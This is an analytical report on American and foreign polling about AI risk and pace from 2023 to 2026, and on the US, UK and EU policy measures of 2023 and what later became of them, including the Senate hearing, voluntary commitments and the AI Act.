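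A bad reaction to chatbots, which had started the debate, is a less likely explanation for Americans' growing concern about AI in general. Opinion of chatbots improved slightly over the same period. YouGov asked in January and in May whether AI programs that generate text were good or bad for society. The share who thought they were good rose from 13% to 19%, and the share who thought they were bad fell from 36% to 34%.

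### Europe, Britain and Asia

Comparing countries also requires consistent wording, which is harder to achieve in several languages. GovAI had professional firms translate its survey and other speakers check the translations. Even then, people in one country may be more willing than people in another to choose "totally agree", or more cautious about criticising the government. The table shows three surveys that included the United States. The KPMG figures come from Axios, and the 2025 Pew figures come from *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

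| Survey | View | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, January–February 2023 | AI requires careful management | 91% (71% totally agree) | 92% in ten European countries (68% totally agree) |
| KPMG, February 2023 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI | 49% | China 86%, India 70%, Singapore 60%, Japan 47%, United Kingdom 45% |
| Pew, 2025 | More concerned than excited | about half | median of 34% across 25 countries, including the US |

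Americans and Europeans gave GovAI almost the same answers. Agreement had also grown in Europe, from 88% in a 2017 survey for the European Commission. That survey asked about "AI and robots", but GovAI's 2018 American study had found that adding robots to the wording made no significant difference. As in the United States, the growth was mostly in strong agreement, with the share who totally agreed rising from 53% to 68%. These results show little about differences between countries because nearly everyone agrees with the statement.

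Pew asked people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. In 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, a level matched only in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In 15 of the 25 countries surveyed, the most common answer was equal concern and excitement. Women, older people, people with less education and people who used the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned. Pew's American surveys don't cover other countries, so they can't show whether Americans were already unusually concerned in 2023.

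KPMG's study, by contrast, found Americans close to the Japanese and British in their confidence in government. People in China, India and Singapore were much more confident that their governments could regulate AI. The Chinese figure may be too high, because people living under an authoritarian government have reasons not to tell a pollster they distrust it. Across the 17 countries surveyed, 71% thought AI regulation was necessary.

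Like Americans, people in Japan seem to have supported regulation but had doubts about the regulator. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2023 poll by the news agency Kyodo in which nearly 70% wanted to regulate the development of AI bots. In KPMG's study, fewer than half of Japanese respondents had confidence in the government to regulate AI.

According to Axios, 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. The figure probably comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). GovAI's largest European sample was also from Britain, with 3,144 of the 9,350 people whom the firm Deltapoll interviewed. GovAI weighted the countries by population so that the large British sample wouldn't skew the European average.

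Public First's British and American respondents differed most clearly over competition with China, with the British leaning towards caution and the Americans towards staying at the frontier.

### A steady total since 2023

Americans' concern about AI did not fade as more of them used ChatGPT. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026, a range that chance alone could nearly explain. Meanwhile, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%. Pew changed its ChatGPT question slightly in 2026, but not in a way that could account for such a large rise.

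Although the total stayed steady, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Expectations about jobs may partly explain the rise among the young. McClain and Park reported that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose only from 69% to 72%.

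Pew's question also can't show whether people who were already mainly concerned have become more so. Other repeated surveys suggest they have. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. The increase was 13 points among voters under 30 and 10 among Democrats. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Daily AI users were about as likely as other people to be worried about it.

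### Is AI moving too fast?

By 2026, several pollsters were asking whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The closest question from 2023 is in the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey. The other results come from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Gottfried and colleagues, and the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported.

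| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, as a share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | none recorded | about 63% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | none recorded | 65% |

The share of people who thought AI was moving too fast was 11 to 15 points higher in 2026 than in 2023. But different pollsters ran the surveys, and AIMS recorded many people as unsure. Among people with an opinion, the increase ranged from 3 to 15 points, depending on the poll. Pew's survey, which used a probability sample of 5,119 adults, shows the largest increase and is the best match for AIMS because both offered "not sure" as an answer. Opinion has probably moved towards "too fast" since 2023, but measuring by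 how much would require a series that asked the same question throughout.

In all four polls, few people wanted AI to go faster. The share was largest in AP-NORC's poll, but even there, eight times as many people thought AI was moving too fast as thought it was moving too slowly.

In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, but Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reported this as the share who "think the technology should be slowed".

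A December 2025 Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage the risks to the country, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries such as China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, and two in ten chose speed. The question gave a reason for each option, but it didn't ask whether people would accept any particular delay. In AIPI's 2023 poll, support for going "slowly and deliberately" was 10 points higher than support for slowing down.

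The voters who wanted care taken with AI disagreed about who should oversee it. In the same poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to do so, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

In September 2026, CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). People hoped AI would bring medical discoveries, even though they expected it to create more problems than it solved.

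A slowdown is compatible with a lead over China only if the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead, or if China slows down too. Many Americans doubt the first condition, since more of them told Pew in June 2026 that China was ahead in AI than that the United States was. If neither condition holds, people who want both a slowdown and a lead have to give up one, and the CBS poll doesn't show which they would choose.

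The AP-NORC results suggest that many people would put human control of AI first. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. However, respondents rated each aim separately and didn't have to choose between them.

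### The growth of a party gap

In 2023, Republicans were somewhat keener than Democrats to slow AI down, though the difference was small. By September 2026, Democrats were more likely to think AI was developing too fast, with 76% saying so compared with 54% of Republicans, according to Pointer.

The questions in the table differ, so the levels in one row aren't comparable with those in another. The gap between the parties is easier to compare because Democrats and Republicans in each poll answered the same question. A positive gap means Democrats were more cautious than Republicans.

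| Poll | Cautious answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Slow AI development | 29% | 43% | −14 |
| YouGov, June 2023 | Support a six-month pause | 53% | 63% | −10 |
| Pew, August 2023 | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| AIPI, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
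| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The AIPI figures come from TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, and the 2026 YouGov figures come from YouGov (2026). Pew's two rows are the strongest evidence of a change because Pew asked the same question each time. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that concern fell by 9 points among Republicans between 2023 and 2025 and rose by 5 among Democrats. Democratic concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, before Donald Trump returned to office.

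The size of the current partisan gap is less certain than its direction. AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points, more than four times the gap YouGov had found about four months earlier. The conflict over AI did sharpen between the two polls, as Trump resisted a slowdown that company leaders had begun to call for. But the CBS News poll, which YouGov conducted about a week before AP-NORC's, found that views on AI didn't closely follow partisanship. Fox News found in December 2025 that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer a careful approach, though majorities of both did.

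One explanation is that people trust a technology less when the other party is in charge of regulating it. In June 2023, under President Biden, 88% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats told Ipsos they did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. By March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew found that 38% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats did not trust the United States to regulate it effectively. Democrats trusted the European Union more. The Rutgers survey found a similar reversal. From late 2024 to August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely changed.

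If trust in the government is what changed, the parties might still agree about the danger, and there is some evidence that they did in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults that month, in which 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans placed AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. But that survey took place almost a year before AP-NORC's, and the parties may have moved apart since.

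In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it highly important to grow the economy and compete with countries such as China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. A Republican who sees AI as dangerous could still judge its pace about right because slowing it might hurt economic growth or competitiveness.

Age differences have become less consistent. Older people were more likely to support a pause in 2023, but in AP-NORC's poll 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Fox News found the opposite in January 2026, when voters aged 65 and over were more likely to think the use of AI was moving too quickly than those under 30. YouGov's results in the early summer were closer to Fox News's, since 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older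 adults.

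## What governments did in 2023, and what part public opinion played

No government made AI companies pause or slow down in 2023. In the United States, officials persuaded leading companies to promise safety testing and later made them report their largest training runs. The European Union agreed on a law with penalties, but most of it would not apply for years. Nearly all of this work had begun before the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its first poll in August, so the institute's polls can't have started it. It is harder to tell whether wider public unease helped.

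| Measure | Date in 2023 | What companies had to do | Could it hold up a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing on AI oversight | 16 May | Nothing | No |
| Voluntary commitments to the White House | 21 July | Keep eight promises, including security testing before release | Only if the company chose to wait |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | 8 September | Nothing unless Congress passed it | Yes, if a regulator refused a licence |
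| Schumer's AI forums | From 13 September | Nothing | No |
| President Biden's executive order | 30 October | Report very large training runs and safety test results | No |
| Bletchley Park summit | 1–2 November | Nothing binding, though some agreed to government testing | No |
| EU agreement on the AI Act | 8 December | Document, test and report on AI once the law applied | Yes, but only from 2026 for general-purpose models |

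### The Senate hearing of 16 May

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology held the hearing. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience who had long criticised AI systems as unreliable.

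John Kennedy, a Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass safety tests, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts to check the results. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company released a product to 100 million people, an agency that could recall products after release, and funding for safety research. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

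These are all forms of accountability. A licence or a safety review could delay a model that failed its tests, but none of the three witnesses proposed slowing the industry as a whole.

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked how a law would define the systems that needed a licence. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of computing used to train a model, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had also suggested for its pause. He would have preferred to list dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A list would target the danger more directly but would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can estimate the computing before training starts but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

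The pause came up only near the end, when Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether the people who had signed FLI's letter were right. Marcus was one of them, but he said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather hold back very large-scale releases until outsiders had reviewed them. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. He objected to a fixed-length pause because it was unclear what anyone would do when it ended, and he thought whether training went ahead should depend on audits and safety tests. Montgomery doubted a pause was practical. Hawley suggested that a pause would help people develop safety standards, as FLI had argued, but he didn't say he supported one.

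Blumenthal then warned that "the world won't wait" and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker, another Democrat, said there would be no pause because no body existed to enforce one. Congress could have created such a body for American companies, though not for foreign ones. Five weeks earlier, about 60% of Americans in YouGov's wording experiment had supported a six-month pause, but no senator at the hearing argued for one.

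### The companies' promises in July

On 21 July, Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments. The aim was to ensure that AI products were safe before the companies released them, according to the Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023). But the White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), sets no standard that a model must meet to count as safe, and no deadline or penalty. It also sets no limit on the pace of development, which the administration expected to "accelerate".

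The promises probably did not slow anything. One was to use red-teaming, in which testers try to misuse a system so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. The law firm WilmerHale noted in its summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), that many AI companies already did this. Altman had told the Senate in May that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it, with help from outside experts. The promise may still have mattered to companies that had tested less, or that would otherwise have dropped their tests when a rival got ahead.

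The government's standards institute had released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks earlier that year, six months before these commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), an update from a privacy campaign group. In September eight more companies made the commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was on the way.

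### A bipartisan framework and Schumer's closed forums

Blumenthal and Hawley announced the strictest American proposal of the year on 8 September. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), they wanted an independent oversight body to license AI companies. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) adds that developers of sophisticated or high-risk models would have to register, and that both the oversight body and private citizens could take action against them. The framework included both the licensing Altman had asked for and the lawsuits Hawley preferred. The senators also proposed export controls and sanctions to keep the technology from hostile countries.

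Licensing, which was popular in polls, would have given a regulator the power to delay a model. But the framework was only an outline. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but Congress never passed one. 10News' *In a split Congress, artificial intelligence is one area of agreement* called AI regulation a "bipartisan bright spot", but also quoted a senator who admitted that the plan did not deal directly with mass unemployment.

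The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September, the day before the Senate's first AI forum, as Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reported. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, organised the forums. At the first, senators met Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. The press and public could not attend; Schumer argued that people would speak more frankly in private. Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, told Vox he was dismayed that technology billionaires had given their views on AI policy behind closed doors. He also thought it extremely undemocratic that technologists set most of society's direction.

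Schumer had held nine forums by December. The companies did not have to do anything as a result. In May 2024 he and three other senators published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left most decisions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

### The executive order, Bletchley Park and the AI Act

Biden's executive order of 30 October was the first American measure of the year that bound the developers of the largest models. Under a Cold War law on defence production, it required them to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected it from theft, and what its safety tests had found. The threshold was about five times the computing that outside researchers estimated OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so it was meant for future models. A company that reported a dangerous result could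 still legally continue training. Congress would have had to pass a law to create the kind of licensing system that Altman and Blumenthal had discussed.

Two days later the British government opened its summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A smaller group of countries, which did not include China, agreed with several leading companies that governments could test new models before release. The countries at the summit did not agree on a pause or on the treaty that PauseAI members were demonstrating for nearby.

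The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any of these, and negotiators added rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 after ChatGPT became popular. Under the deal of 8 December, the law would prohibit a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and set strict rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them. Developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, would also normally have to assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but they would not need permission to release it.

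In the United States, the number of AI bills grew much faster than the number of AI laws. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of Congress introduced 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, but passed no comprehensive law. State legislators introduced 191, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before. Only 14 became law, and many of those dealt with narrow subjects such as police use of AI or fake videos in political advertisements.

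### The arguments against slowing down

Competition with China was the main argument against a slowdown, both in Washington and in the companies' public statements. When Peter Welch, a Democrat, asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry so much that China or someone else made faster progress. Marcus answered a similar warning from Blumenthal by distinguishing research from deployment, saying the United States could keep up with its rivals in research while companies tested a new product on a million people before releasing it to a billion. This is a good reply if the danger comes from widespread use, but it is weaker if the most capable models could cause harm before they reach the public.

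Altman also argued against holding back releases. He said that OpenAI released imperfect systems early so that people and institutions had time to understand them and work out what rules they needed. He thought it "would not go well" if a company built a very powerful system in secret and released it all at once. On this view, pausing releases but not research could make things worse, because each new product would be a bigger jump from the last.

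A pause in training would avoid that problem, since the models waiting for release would not get any stronger. Early release can also speed up the whole industry. Marcus told the senators that competition with Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had forced Google's parent company to rush out products and put less emphasis on safety. The argument for gradual release is therefore stronger for a company with no close rivals.

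### The arguments against new rules

Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it with regulation. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* reported that industry leaders welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules.

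Montgomery argued that existing regulators could already handle many of the harms. A bank that refuses someone credit because of their race breaks the law whether a person or a program made the decision. Chris Coons, a Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a licence. His comparison works best for a few large and dangerous systems. Mazie Hirono, another Democrat, pointed out that a rule to label AI-made images would not need a licensing system, and Altman agreed that licences were for more powerful future models.

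Hawley objected that agencies usually end up serving the industries they are supposed to watch. He proposed letting people who had been harmed sue the companies instead. Marcus thought lawsuits were useful but too slow, since they can take a decade, and badly suited to harms like mass misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself. The threat is powerful when a company can predict what it might have to pay for, but less so when nobody knows which laws apply, which Marcus said was often the case with AI.

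The suspicion that the companies wanted regulation for their own benefit was harder to answer. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry controls its regulator or shapes the rules to suit itself. Marcus warned that new rules might do little more than burden small companies so heavily that only big ones could comply. If getting a licence cost $5 million in tests and legal fees, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million model but double the cost of a $5 million one.

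Altman agreed with Marcus about the danger. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, to leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. An exemption for smaller models would solve the problem in the example, but a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would still have to meet the full cost once its models grew large enough. Altman also thought a small number of leading companies would be easier to watch, while Booker and Marcus worried more about the power those companies would have.

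Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, was suspicious of OpenAI's calls for regulation. She told Vox that OpenAI always qualified them, for instance by asking for rules on AGI or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Vox also reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its rules. AI Now wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then set simple, clear rules that required companies to prove their systems were harmless.

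These two accusations partly conflict. If OpenAI wanted heavy rules to keep out rivals, it had little reason to weaken European rules that those rivals would also have to follow. Its lobbying is better evidence that it wanted light rules for its existing products. It could have wanted both strict licences for future models and few duties for current ones. Even if it did, a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be good policy. Whether licensing would have made AI safer depended on the tests and who ran them.

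### Did polls influence politicians?

In its launch statement, the AI Policy Institute argued that majority support for a slowdown gave politicians an incentive to back one, and it planned to use its polls to build relationships with lawmakers. If this theory explains what happened in 2023, politicians should have acted after seeing polls and chosen policies that the polls showed to be popular. They might also have cited the polls when explaining their decisions.

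AIPI's first poll came too late to have prompted most of these government actions. AIPI released it on 9 August, 12 weeks after the May hearing. YouGov finished the interviews on 21 July, the same day the companies announced their promises. The White House said that day that it was already working on an executive order and mentioned Britain's plan to host a summit. Schumer had announced his forums in June. In its statement, AIPI promised to analyse existing proposals from Schumer, Blumenthal and two members of the House. The Hill's report on the poll, *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, described a Congress that was still weighing how to regulate the industry. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework came out after the poll, but the senators had already discussed licences and lawsuits in May.

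Politicians could have learned from polls that other organisations had published earlier, but no senator or witness cited a poll about AI during the May hearing, which lasted nearly three hours. Hawley mentioned surveys only to discuss a study that found language models could predict people's answers to them. He worried that campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to manipulate voters. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said that the Senate was designed to slow down lawmaking and not to "react to public sentiment".

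The July fact sheet doesn't cite a poll either, although it groups four of the eight promises under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust". The lack of citations is only weak evidence that polls played no part, since politicians may read polls in private and prefer not to admit they follow them. Altman and several senators also spoke in general terms about public anxiety or interest, which they could have learned about from constituents or the news.

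At least six of the senators said that Congress had failed to regulate social media or that they did not want to repeat its mistakes. Coons said that Congress must not be as late with AI. The week before, Durbin's committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children. Voters, particularly parents, probably prompted some of the senators' regret, so public anger about social media may have indirectly affected AI policy.

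Experts and companies had a more visible influence than polls. Hawley raised the pause letter. Blumenthal opposed a pause on the grounds that foreign scientists and adversaries would not stop. He also quoted Altman's statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate before to "plead with us to regulate them". The companies' willingness to be regulated made it easier to act, and may help explain why the first result was a set of promises they were ready to make.

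The measures did not match majority opinion well. In July, 71% of respondents told Ipsos that Congress should turn the companies' promises into law, but it did not. Majorities in YouGov's polls supported a pause, but no government tried to impose one. Politicians did act on testing and on labels for AI-made content, which were also popular, but companies had already accepted both.

This result is consistent with AIPI's theory, because the institute had conceded that AI did not yet matter much to voters. Schumer's decision to hold his forums behind closed doors also fits, since a senator who hoped to win votes by challenging AI executives would have wanted an audience. But the theory predicts action only when voters care, so it can't explain why politicians did so much about AI in 2023, when few voters cared about it.

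Politicians could also have influenced public opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that, on issues that divide the parties, people tend to adopt the views of politicians they support. AI did not clearly divide the parties in 2023, but voters who saw Democrats and Republicans agree that it was dangerous might have become more worried. Support for a pause held steady between April and August, which suggests that the hearing and the commitments had no large effect on it.

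### How local officials' views changed

The best evidence of what politicians thought before and after ChatGPT's release comes from two surveys of local elected officials. The research organisation CivicPulse ran them for Hatz and colleagues, using random samples of officials from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. It asked 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 whether the government should regulate AI.

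| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |

For simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error for the overall change is about 6 points, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. Republicans appear to have changed much more than Democrats, but the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis. The two samples contained different people, so the results can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Officials who agreed to take part may also have differed from those who declined.

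Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects up to 2100. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who expected positive effects fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected negative effects rose from 35% to 55%. But their support did not change significantly for any specific policy, such as stronger antitrust rules or a tax on robots. Like the public, they seem to have become more certain that the government should act, but not about which policies it should adopt.

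The second survey took place around the time of the Senate hearing and ended before AIPI launched publicly. Local officials and ordinary Americans therefore became more cautious over roughly the same period, most likely because both had seen ChatGPT and the news about it. This shared cause would make politicians look responsive to public opinion even if neither group had influenced the other.

These officials had little power over AI companies, and Hatz and colleagues warn against applying the results to Congress. Across both years, 57% of them thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions. Still, local politicians can influence state laws, and states later passed rules that Congress would not.

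### What became of the measures

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty to report large training runs after less than 15 months. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Altman had recommended a similar requirement in 2023, but by then he was warning senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

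Without a federal law, the debate moved to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules. Marcus had raised a similar concern in 2023, when he warned about the cost of training separate models for different places. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups had all campaigned against it, so the vote can't be credited to public opinion alone. But the vote went against the wishes of several of the largest technology companies, which had consented to most of the 2023 measures.

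In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the two most important state laws for frontier developers had already passed their legislatures. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI.

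The countries that met at Bletchley Park held further summits, but their agreement did not last. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. That same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Of the 2023 measures, only the AI Act became binding law and is still in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Most of the duties for high-risk uses were also due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

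The White House went back to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody could enforce it in court.
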